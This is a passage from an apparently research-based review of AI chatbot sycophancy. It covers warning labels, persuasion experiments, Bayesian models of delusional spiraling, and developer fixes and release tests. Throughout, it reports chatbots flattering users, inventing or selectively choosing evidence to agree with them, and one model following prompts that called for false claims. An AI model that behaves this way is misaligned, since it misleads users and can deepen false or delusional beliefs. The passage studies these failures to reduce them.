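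*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested a more ambitious approach than a banner. It examined whether lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing could reduce the effects of sycophancy when people work with a chatbot over several turns. The experiment had 60 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.15, which Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite that study when they suggest that knowing a little about how a chatbot works can give people a false sense of understanding and make them rely on it more.

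The researchers also caution that warnings may offer a "false sense of protection". But the estimates suggest that people who saw warnings in this experiment felt slightly less in the right than those who didn't, and they should have felt more in the right if warnings had made them careless. The danger seems greater for lawmakers than for users, since lawmakers may believe they have dealt with the problem by requiring a banner.

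AI can sway skeptical people in other settings too. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown with user reviews, most participants were skeptical of the summaries. They ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so. If people already distrust a source and it sways them anyway, a warning to distrust it is unlikely to help much. The paper suggests showing people afterwards which source had actually influenced them more. A chatbot company could similarly ask users for their opinion before and after a conversation and show them the change.

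### Warnings that did reduce persuasion

Other experiments show that a short message can make people resist a chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three rounds to talk each person out of one of these beliefs, and was told to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up.

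Before the conversation, the researchers warned some participants that ChatGPT might be biased against their party. Republicans read that its training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material. A stronger warning added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Other participants read only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this, and a control group read nothing.

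Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the stronger partisan warning. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent), and the lighter version reduced it by 23 percent. In the control group, 34.4 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the stronger warning.

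People who saw the stronger warning wrote more. DiGiuseppe and Robison analyzed the transcripts and found that these people also argued more, with little sign that they were more dismissive. General trust in AI chatbots fell by only *d* = 0.10, while the mistaken belief ended up 0.22 standard deviations stronger than in the control group. The sycophancy banners had a similarly small effect on trust but no clear effect on judgment, so how much trust falls is a poor guide to how much a warning protects people.

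The warning worked only in that it made ChatGPT less persuasive. Because ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, people who resisted it more kept more of their misconceptions. The stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20), although doing so is one way they might guard against sycophancy.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a larger effect without mentioning political parties. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. They chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner during it. For the third group, the label before the chat also quoted the chatbot's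 instructions: the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and the order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points when people had read the instructions. Those people also argued back more and saw the conversation as more manipulative. Because they learned the intent, the method and the order to conceal it at the same time, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Learning that a campaign wants to hide its aim from you may be especially off-putting.

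Hidden adaptation to the user may also lose some of its appeal once people know about it, but the evidence is much weaker. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that sometimes adapted to their bodily signals. Before they were told about this, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the same chatbot without adaptation. The difference was smaller after they were told. However, they were always told halfway through the session, so their ratings may have changed for other reasons, such as tiredness or getting used to the chatbot. The study is also small, with 96 conversations, and the ratings measure how persuasive the chatbot seemed, not how much it persuaded people.

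### Why people resist a bias against them more easily

One explanation is that people already want to argue with a chatbot they think is on the other side, and a warning makes them feel justified in doing so. If the chatbot is on their side, they would have to argue against their own views. Hedrih reports that Rathje and colleagues' participants showed the same asymmetry without any warning, since they tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased.

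DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that this goes beyond loyalty to a party's policies. The partisan warning also worked when the mistaken belief conflicted with the person's own party, such as among Republicans who favored rent control. People seem to have been resisting an opponent rather than defending a party position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose participants also learned that the chatbot was working for someone else, found no evidence that the effect of disclosing the instructions depended on how much a person supported the policy beforehand. This suggests that people can become wary of an agenda even when they have some sympathy with it.

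If a sycophantic chatbot promotes any agenda, it is the user's own, and it does so by accident. The people running a campaign can disclose its purpose, but OpenAI did not plan for its April 2025 update to flatter people, so it had no such purpose to disclose in a banner. An honest warning about unintended behavior can only describe what the chatbot tends to do, which gives users nobody to be angry with.

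The difference may also come from how specific the warnings were. Participants in the campaign experiment knew which position the chatbot would argue for, so they could be skeptical of every argument for it. The sycophancy banner told people that the chatbot may agree with them "even when you are wrong". To use it, they first had to decide whether they were wrong, which is what many people ask a chatbot to help them find out. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that users may not think the warning applies to them. People often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects themselves, a tendency psychologists call the third-person effect.

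Discounting a chatbot's agreement also doesn't tell users what the chatbot left out. When Cheng and colleagues compared replies in their study of conflicts, replies from the sycophantic chatbot were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective.

Emotion may also matter. The sycophancy warnings did not reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt. In Ibrahim and colleagues' earlier three-week study, feeling understood was a large part of the sycophantic chatbot's appeal. If the chatbot influences people mainly through that feeling, a warning aimed at their considered opinion of it won't reduce its influence, as research on obvious flattery between people would suggest. But the label experiment didn't test whether people thought they were in the right because they felt understood.

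A simpler possibility is that the warnings reduced the chatbots' influence by about the same proportion, but the chatbots had different amounts of influence to begin with. ChatGPT moved DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If the sycophantic chatbot made people feel only 0.3 standard deviations more in the right than they otherwise would have, a 28 percent reduction would be about 0.08, which is what the short warning produced. The sycophancy experiments had no non-sycophantic group, so the chatbot's initial influence is unknown, and the experiments cannot yet establish that people are worse at resisting a bias in their favor.

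Researchers could separate these explanations by testing specific and vague warnings on chatbots that side with or against the user. A specific warning could quote the chatbot's instruction to treat the user as having done nothing wrong, rather than say that it "may" agree. If that reduced the chatbot's influence as much as an equally specific warning about a hostile chatbot, vague wording would be the likely explanation. If only the warning about the hostile chatbot worked, motive would be the better explanation. In either case, companies couldn't use the specific warning as a label, because their products have no such instruction to quote.

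A targeted notice could be more specific than any banner because it would point to a particular reply. None of the experiments on sycophancy warnings described here tested such a notice, and detecting which replies need one is still a research problem. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) addresses how to identify harmful cases as they occur, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) concerns interfaces that detect manipulation in AI conversations and help users defend against it.

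### Standing disclaimers about errors

Chatbots have long carried a notice that they can make mistakes. The closest test of such a notice is the general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which told people that AI systems may be biased and advised treating them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". It had almost no effect, as people who read it agreed with their mistaken belief 0.017 standard deviations more than people who read nothing, compared with 0.22 for the strong partisan warning.

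This doesn't prove that disclaimers are useless. The message also said that AI systems are designed to give balanced answers, which may have reassured people. More importantly, ChatGPT had instructions to tell the truth in that experiment, so even a perfect disclaimer shouldn't have made people reject its arguments. A better test would have the chatbot make some mistakes and measure whether a disclaimer helped people catch more of them without also leading people to reject more correct statements. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether disclaimers about mistakes have the same limits as AI disclosures, but they didn't test a disclaimer of that kind.

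Even if a disclaimer made people check more facts, it would help only with the false claims in a sycophantic reply, not with undeserved praise or missing criticism.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The evidence against simple AI disclosures is stronger than the evidence against sycophancy warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment ruled out the AI label changing persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction (*d* = 0.15), while most of the sycophancy comparisons failed this kind of test. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect from their AI disclosure. In Cheng and colleagues' study, whether advice about a conflict was labeled as coming from an AI or a human made no meaningful difference to how much sycophancy influenced people.

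People mostly know already that they are talking to a chatbot. Between 98 and 99 percent of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants correctly said that they had talked to one, including those who saw no label. Almost 30 percent of the unlabeled group even remembered a label that wasn't there. The researchers can rule out that people overlooked the label, since 97.8 percent of those shown it recalled it afterwards. A label may still be useful where people can't tell, for example when a social media post might come from a person or a machine.

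Lawmakers who favor repeated reminders during long conversations are often worried about dependence and delusion rather than persuasion. These experiments provide little evidence about those problems, because each lasted one session and recruited people from the general public for paid surveys. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for three months, or who has come to believe it is conscious, may not be among the 98 percent. A reminder could matter more to that person, or they could already have reconciled it with their attachment or belief, like the participant in Moore and colleagues' chat logs who knew the chatbot was a machine and stayed attached to it.

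Reminders could also hurt isolated users. Some people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder doesn't correct any mistake. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a message that no person is listening may make the loneliness worse, and it could arrive in the middle of a conversation about suicide. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) provides some indirect support. If feeling heard comforts isolated users, a label might take some of that comfort away.

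The AI disclosure in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not detectably reduce how understood or cared for people felt. This is somewhat reassuring about the average user, but the experiment tested a single unobtrusive banner, and an average could hide harm to a small number of lonely people. That harm is plausible but unproven. To test for it, researchers could follow isolated users for several weeks, with and without repeated reminders, and measure distress, contact with other people and time spent with the chatbot. They would also need to try a message that suggests an action, such as contacting a particular friend, because a reminder that makes someone leave a chatbot helps only if they have better support elsewhere.

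## Could a fully informed user correct for sycophancy?

The sycophancy labels in the experiments may have done little because people ignored them or assumed they applied to someone else. Mathematical models can rule out these explanations by assuming a user who forgets nothing, reasons perfectly and knows how the chatbot behaves. If even that user often reached false conclusions, better wording wouldn't be enough to make warnings work.

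Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to study delusional spirals, in which a user grows more and more confident of something false during a long conversation.

### The model

The model concerns one yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts undecided, at 50 percent, and each round of conversation has four steps:

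1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in line with her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each piece supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it acts sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
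4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything, and if she changes her mind, it changes sides with her.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 percent confident in the falsehood. With that much confidence, someone might, for example, cancel a vaccination appointment.

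Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A user who trusts the chatbot takes every report as honest. Evidence for a claim is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each message supporting the falsehood multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and each message against it divides them by 1.5. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, and 99 percent confidence means odds of 99 to 1. Since

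$$1.5^{11} \approx 86.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5^{12} \approx 129.7$$

she gets there once she has received 12 more messages for the falsehood than against it.

With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent, however long she talks. Sycophancy raises this chance through a feedback loop. A message supporting the falsehood makes her more likely to voice it in the next round, which makes another such message more likely. Once she voices it nearly every time, the chatbot supports it with probability 0.4 + 0.6π. If π is above 1/6, that probability exceeds one half, and her belief then tends to move further from the truth as the conversation continues.

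In the simulations, the trusting user failed more often than she did with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1, and her failure rate rose to 50 percent at π = 1. At π = 1 the chatbot makes up every report to please her, so she is equally likely to end up certain of the truth or of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents evidence at random, regardless of her opinion. It misled fewer trusting users at every value of π, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of false information alone.

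### What the informed user does differently

Suppose now that the user knows that π is 0.5 and that the chatbot may invent evidence. If the opinion she voices is true, the chatbot will support it 80 percent of the time, and if it is false, 70 percent of the time. A confirming message therefore multiplies her odds by only

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{3}{5}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{5}} = \frac{0.8}{0.7} = \frac{8}{7}$$

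and she needs about 35 in a row to reach 99 percent. A message that contradicts her keeps its full weight of 1.5, because a sycophantic reply never disagrees. One disagreement cancels about three agreements.

The informed user in the paper has a harder task. She knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic, so she begins by treating every value of π as equally likely and learns from the conversation. This turns out to protect her well against constant agreement, because a long run of it suggests that the chatbot would agree with anything. By this reference's own calculation, after *n* confirmations of the same falsehood her odds on it are

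$$\frac{\int_0^1 (0.6+0.4\pi)^n\,d\pi}{\int_0^1 (0.4+0.6\pi)^n\,d\pi} = 1.5 \times \frac{1-0.6^{\,n+1}}{1-0.4^{\,n+1}}$$

which stays below 1.5 however large *n* gets. A chatbot that agrees with everything she says can never make her more than 60 percent confident in the falsehood.

The informed user goes wrong in a different way, when she voices the truth and the chatbot, acting impartially, happens to draw evidence against it. The reply looks honest because it contradicts her, so she gives it full weight and then trusts the chatbot more. The chatbot has to disagree fairly often to earn this trust, so moderate sycophancy is more dangerous to her than extreme sycophancy. In the simulations, her failure rate was much lower than the trusting user's, but for π from 0.1 to 0.5 it was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. It fell from 0.6 upward.

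Moderate sycophancy is also harder to detect. The model's settings determine how often each kind of chatbot agrees with her:

| Chatbot | Agrees when she voices the falsehood | Agrees when she voices the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| May invent evidence, π = 1/3 | 60% | 73% |
| May invent evidence, π = 1/2 | 70% | 80% |
| May invent evidence, π = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Reports only true facts, π = 1 | 64% | 84% |

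At π = 1/3, the chatbot agrees with a falsehood exactly as often as an impartial chatbot agrees with the truth. A user who voices only the falsehood can't tell whether she is wrong and the chatbot is sycophantic, or she is right and the chatbot is impartial. She could find out by arguing the other side. An impartial chatbot would then agree 40 percent of the time if her original opinion was right, while the sycophantic one would agree 73 percent of the time if it was wrong. But as she grows surer of her opinion, she runs this test less and less often.

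The last row of the table describes what Chandra and colleagues call a factual sycophant, which never invents anything but picks whichever true fact suits the user. They compare it to a chatbot that cites its sources but still aims to please. If the user voices the falsehood, both pieces of evidence contradict her 36 percent of the time, and the chatbot has to report one of them. So even at its most sycophantic, it agrees with a falsehood 64 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent that would be normal if she were right.

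Restricting the chatbot to facts helped the trusting user, though her failure rate still rose with π. The informed user did worse with the factual sycophant than with one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that she finds selection harder to detect than invention. She probably also does worse because facts are real evidence even when the chatbot has selected them. A user who knows that π is 0.5 should multiply her odds by 18/13 after each confirmation, so 15 in a row are enough to bring her to 99 percent confidence.

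It isn't clear which value of π describes real products. Chandra and colleagues take a rough range of 50 to 70 percent from SycEval, the test in which a simulated user disputes an answer. But SycEval's overall rate of 58.2 percent includes many cases in which the model corrected a wrong answer. The model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases. The value of π for real products could easily lie in the range where sycophancy is hard to detect.

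### How much danger remains

*Derivation of Kerridge’s law* (Fowlie, 2021) proves a theorem that limits how often the informed user can become confident in a falsehood. When a user who started at even odds first reaches 99 percent confidence in a falsehood, the conversation so far must be at least 99 times as likely in a world where the falsehood is true as in the real one. The probabilities of all such conversations add up to at most 1 in the world where the falsehood is true, so they add up to at most 1/99 in the real one. This limit holds however long she talks and whatever makes her stop.

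Applying the law to the model of Chandra and colleagues is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in their paper:

$$P(\text{ever 99\% sure of the falsehood}) \;\le\; \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = \frac{1}{99} \approx 1\%$$

The limit requires the user to have a correct model of the chatbot, which the informed user has. *Frequentist bounds for Bayesian sequential hypothesis testing* (2024) states the law for hypotheses that completely fix the probabilities of the data, and "vaccines are safe" does not do that while π is unknown. The 1/99 is therefore an average over the values of π that the user considered possible at the start, and the rate for one particular value can be higher. If she had given equal weight to the 11 simulated values, the rate could in principle reach 11 percent at one of them, but only if she never failed at any of the others.

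In Chandra and colleagues' model, informing the user removes most of the danger. The trusting user's failure rate climbs to 50 percent, while the informed user's averages about 1 percent or less, close to the rate with an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues emphasize the effect that remains, writing in their abstract that it "persists" when users know about sycophancy. They recommend dealing with sycophancy directly because awareness campaigns will probably not eliminate the problem. They quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people", and they are right that a small rate can mean many victims. But multiplying the model's rate by a billion assumes that everyone has a long conversation about something false, starts undecided and has no other source of information.

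The results depend most on the assumption that the user starts undecided. Someone who starts with 1 percent confidence in the falsehood needs 23 net messages instead of 12, even if she trusts the chatbot completely. An informed user with the same starting belief has at most about a 1 in 9,800 chance of failure, instead of 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues found that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowered every failure rate but left the pattern unchanged. Few people are undecided about whether they live in a simulation, so the model describes contested questions better than the outlandish beliefs that prompted it.

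Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory in economics about influencing people who know exactly what you are doing. Suppose that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt seems to be at least 50 percent. A prosecutor can design an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and 60 percent of defendants are convicted, twice the share who are guilty. The judge knows the method and still can't do better by ignoring the results. But the prosecutor can't make the judge's beliefs wrong on average, since defendants who seem 50 percent likely to be guilty are guilty half the time. Kerridge's law depends on the same fact. A sycophantic chatbot can influence which informed users become certain, but it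 can't make their certainty generally unjustified.

### Users who expect no bias

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) examine a user who doesn't know about the bias. She guesses how something works and mentions her guess to a chatbot, which gives her examples that would be typical if the guess were right. She treats these examples as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, beliefs are distributed exactly as they were before the exchange, so the users as a group learn nothing. But each user becomes steadily more confident in her initial guess. The proof doesn't assume wishful thinking or reluctance to admit mistakes.

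They tested this on 557 people using a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12 from a chatbot told to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one told to challenge them.

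| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to challenge the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Users of the chatbot without such instructions did about as badly as users of the one told to confirm guesses. A fifth version, told to praise participants, also had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule. The difference between random and ordinary sequences is large and clear, but some of the other differences are weak. For example, users of the chatbot told to challenge guesses did not do significantly better than users of the one told to confirm them. More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 percent against 1.8 percent),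 which may have distorted the comparison of confidence.

Nobody in the experiment received a warning, so it can't show how much one would help. The theory suggests that a participant who knew the chatbot had chosen 8-10-12 to fit her guess would see that the sequence was no evidence of whether the guess was right, so her confidence shouldn't rise. But she still wouldn't have seen 2-8-14, the sequence that would have corrected her. Similarly, when π is high, the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model learns to disregard the chatbot, and her belief stays near 50 percent.

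### Users who expect it

Conlon and Schwardmann make the most optimistic argument about informed users. They offer it to explain why an ordinary chatbot in their experiment brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In their model, two users disagree about the best choice. The chatbot has useful but imperfect information and shifts its advice toward each user's leaning by an amount β. Users know from experience that chatbots do this, so they subtract the shift they expect, written β̄, and act partly on what is left. The gap between the two users then changes by

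$$w\,\big[\,2(\beta - \bar{\beta}) - \text{gap}\,\big]$$

where *w* is the weight they give the advice. If the chatbot is exactly as sycophantic as they expect, the first term vanishes and the gap shrinks by the fraction *w*, no matter how large β is. Sycophancy does harm only when it exceeds expectations, and it has to exceed them by half the original gap before advice stops bringing the users together.

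In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot closed 0.22 standard deviations of a 1.03 standard deviation gap, so *w* in this formula would be about 0.21 if users expected the right amount of sycophancy. The version with extra sycophancy closed only 0.03. For that, it would have had to shift its advice by about 0.44 standard deviations more than users expected, which is plausible for a chatbot designed to be more sycophantic than any product on the market.

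Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure what participants expected, so the fit of the numbers doesn't show that people correct for sycophancy. Their main evidence is that people who use AI at least weekly converged more. But those people also rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice. A direct test would be to tell some users of the extra-sycophantic version how slanted it is. If the decoding argument is right, their choices should converge about as much as those of people using the ordinary chatbot.

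The model also makes correction unusually easy. The chatbot's message is its honest view plus a shift, so a user who knows the size of the shift can subtract it. That may work for an inflated estimate of how much a fund will earn, but not when the chatbot has left something out. Conlon and Schwardmann's own data suggest that the selection of arguments is what matters, since the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and much better than flattery.

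The theories differ mostly on what users know. Batista and Griffiths' participants had little reason to suspect that the clues in a number game were slanted toward their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, had probably seen ChatGPT agree with people before. The same person may discount a chatbot's praise without realizing that its examples are also biased.

### What real users lack

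The informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies and how strong each piece of evidence is, which is much more than she could learn from a label. A user who reads that a chatbot "may agree with you" learns only that π is above zero. A notice giving the true π would be more useful, because the limit of 1/99 would then apply to that chatbot and not just to an average over possible ones. But no single value of π would be right for every topic.

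Real replies are also much harder to weigh than headlines with known odds. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one chatbot called a user's thought about stillness and machine sentience "a huge potential angle" for research and philosophy. Nobody knows how much more likely a chatbot is to give that reply when the idea is good than when it is bad. Each round in the model also brings new evidence, while a real chatbot can repeat one point in different words for weeks. A user who counts every repetition as new evidence will become far too confident.

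Chandra and colleagues point to two people who kept spiraling into delusion even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them: Eugene Torres, the accountant who believed he was living in a simulated reality, and Allan Brooks, the recruiter with the supposed mathematical discovery. Other users notice the flattery and welcome it, whereas the ideal user wants only to know whether a claim is true.

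Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop is real. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed the same logs, in which chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 percent of their messages and users did so in 15.3 percent. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the data significantly better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. These users had already come to harm, so the result doesn't show how often such loops start.

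Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. No real user could reason better than she does, but she has no search engine or friends to consult, and she can't close the chat. A real user can ask someone else, which may protect them better than perfect reasoning about a single biased source.

Which answers users check then matters, because companies can adapt to it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their topic. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making at least some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing directly from agreement. If users check all answers at the same rate, the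 company still isn't honest in the model, because it does best by giving answers further from users' beliefs than honest answers would be. These results are theoretical and don't show that any company behaves this way. But people naturally check what surprises them, and a warning that led them to check welcome answers too would at least weaken the incentive to flatter.

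## Can developers reduce sycophancy in the chatbot itself?

A legal duty to make chatbots less sycophantic would make little sense unless developers knew how to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large reductions in sycophancy since 2025, and outside tests partly confirm them. It is less clear whether newer models have become better at judging when to agree or only harder to persuade.

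### Changing what training rewards

The most direct fix is to penalize sycophancy during training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, then used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts that could provoke a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In an early A/B test, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

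These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures, and GPT-4o was easy to improve on. If the evaluation resembled the score used in training, GPT-5 may have learned to score well without becoming equally frank elsewhere. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 in its own tests, so at least some of the improvement is real.

Anthropic first measured how often its chatbot, Claude, was sycophantic with real users. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier flagged sycophancy, such as abandoning a position under pressure or praising an idea more than it deserved, in 9 percent of these conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about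 relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12 percent of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 percent of those in which the user didn't. People pushed back most often when discussing relationships. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticize Claude's first assessment or give it a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

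Anthropic tested its next models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused this, because much else changed between the two models. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may also have made the new one look better. But a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said, which made the test harder.

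OpenAI's 0.052 and Anthropic's 9 percent come from different conversations, graders and definitions, so they can't tell a customer which company's chatbot is franker.

### Instructions and rewritten questions

A company can change a chatbot's system prompt within hours, without retraining the model. OpenAI made an emergency change to ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025, which Simon Willison's blog reproduces. OpenAI removed a line telling ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and added one telling it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It later confirmed that the deleted line had not caused the sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card describes system prompts as easy to modify but less powerful than further training.

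Rewording a prompt can work better than telling a model how to behave. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. Their responses to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the institute's sycophancy scale. Statements with "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than those with "I believe", which produced more than plain statements.

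The institute then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another, which saw only the question, answered it.

If the man with the food truck wrote that trucks in his city need no permit, the second model would receive only the question of whether they need one. This removes his opinion but doesn't add anything he forgot. If he asked about his budget and left out insurance, the model would still have to identify the omission. A person describing a quarrel would still be giving only one side of it. The institute tested single synthetic messages on topics with no clearly correct answer, so the method still needs testing in long conversations with real users. Meanwhile, people can rephrase their own statements as questions,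 and a warning could specifically recommend this.

### Tests that can stop a release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as "launch-blocking", as it does other safety risks. A test for such problems can stop a release only if the company decides beforehand what result counts as a failure.

An update in August 2026 shows how much discretion developers have without such a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, includes a deliberately difficult test with simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 percent with the previous model to 90.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway, reporting no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users and saying it would keep monitoring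 it. Releasing it may have been the right decision, but OpenAI also had favorable results from real users when it released the flattering GPT-4o.

The report's table of contents includes emotional reliance but lists no test of sycophancy. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention sycophancy either. Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which sound like the opposite fault. Progress can also reverse. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models because it more often followed system prompts that called for false claims, a failure related to sycophancy even though it doesn't involve flattering the user.

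Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that the model performs similarly to its predecessor in safety and tone. Readers can't tell from that comparison how often either model is sycophantic.

Outsiders can measure a chatbot's sycophancy themselves. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 percent of the time. In a new conversation, the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict in 5.3 percent of replies, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so in 55.7 percent. All eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google did so in at most 17.5 percent. These results show that some companies have greatly reduced this form of sycophancy, although the paper argues that companies are unlikely to eliminate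 sycophancy because it keeps users engaged.

### When a franker model is only more stubborn

A chatbot that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of how often it gives in, but it would also reject users' correct suggestions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* The suggestions came from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, and half of them were correct.

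Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 percent of the time and the trustworthy source 27 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 percent of the time and the source 98 percent of the time. Opus looks much less sycophantic judging only by how often each model followed the user, but Sonnet favored the source over the user by 20 percentage points and Opus by only 6. Telling models not to be sycophantic made them less likely to follow either the user or the source.

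The same researchers also told models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much as when the user would see the answer. On factual questions, sycophancy may therefore come less from seeking approval than from giving an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. If so, a crude fix will also make a model less responsive to good evidence.

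*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports this side effect in four small open models trained on four sets of questions. The researchers first trained the models only to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. The models then gave in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 they also became worse at correcting mistakes when shown a reference note. In the most extreme case, the rate of giving in fell by 33 percentage points and the rate of warranted corrections fell by about 50.

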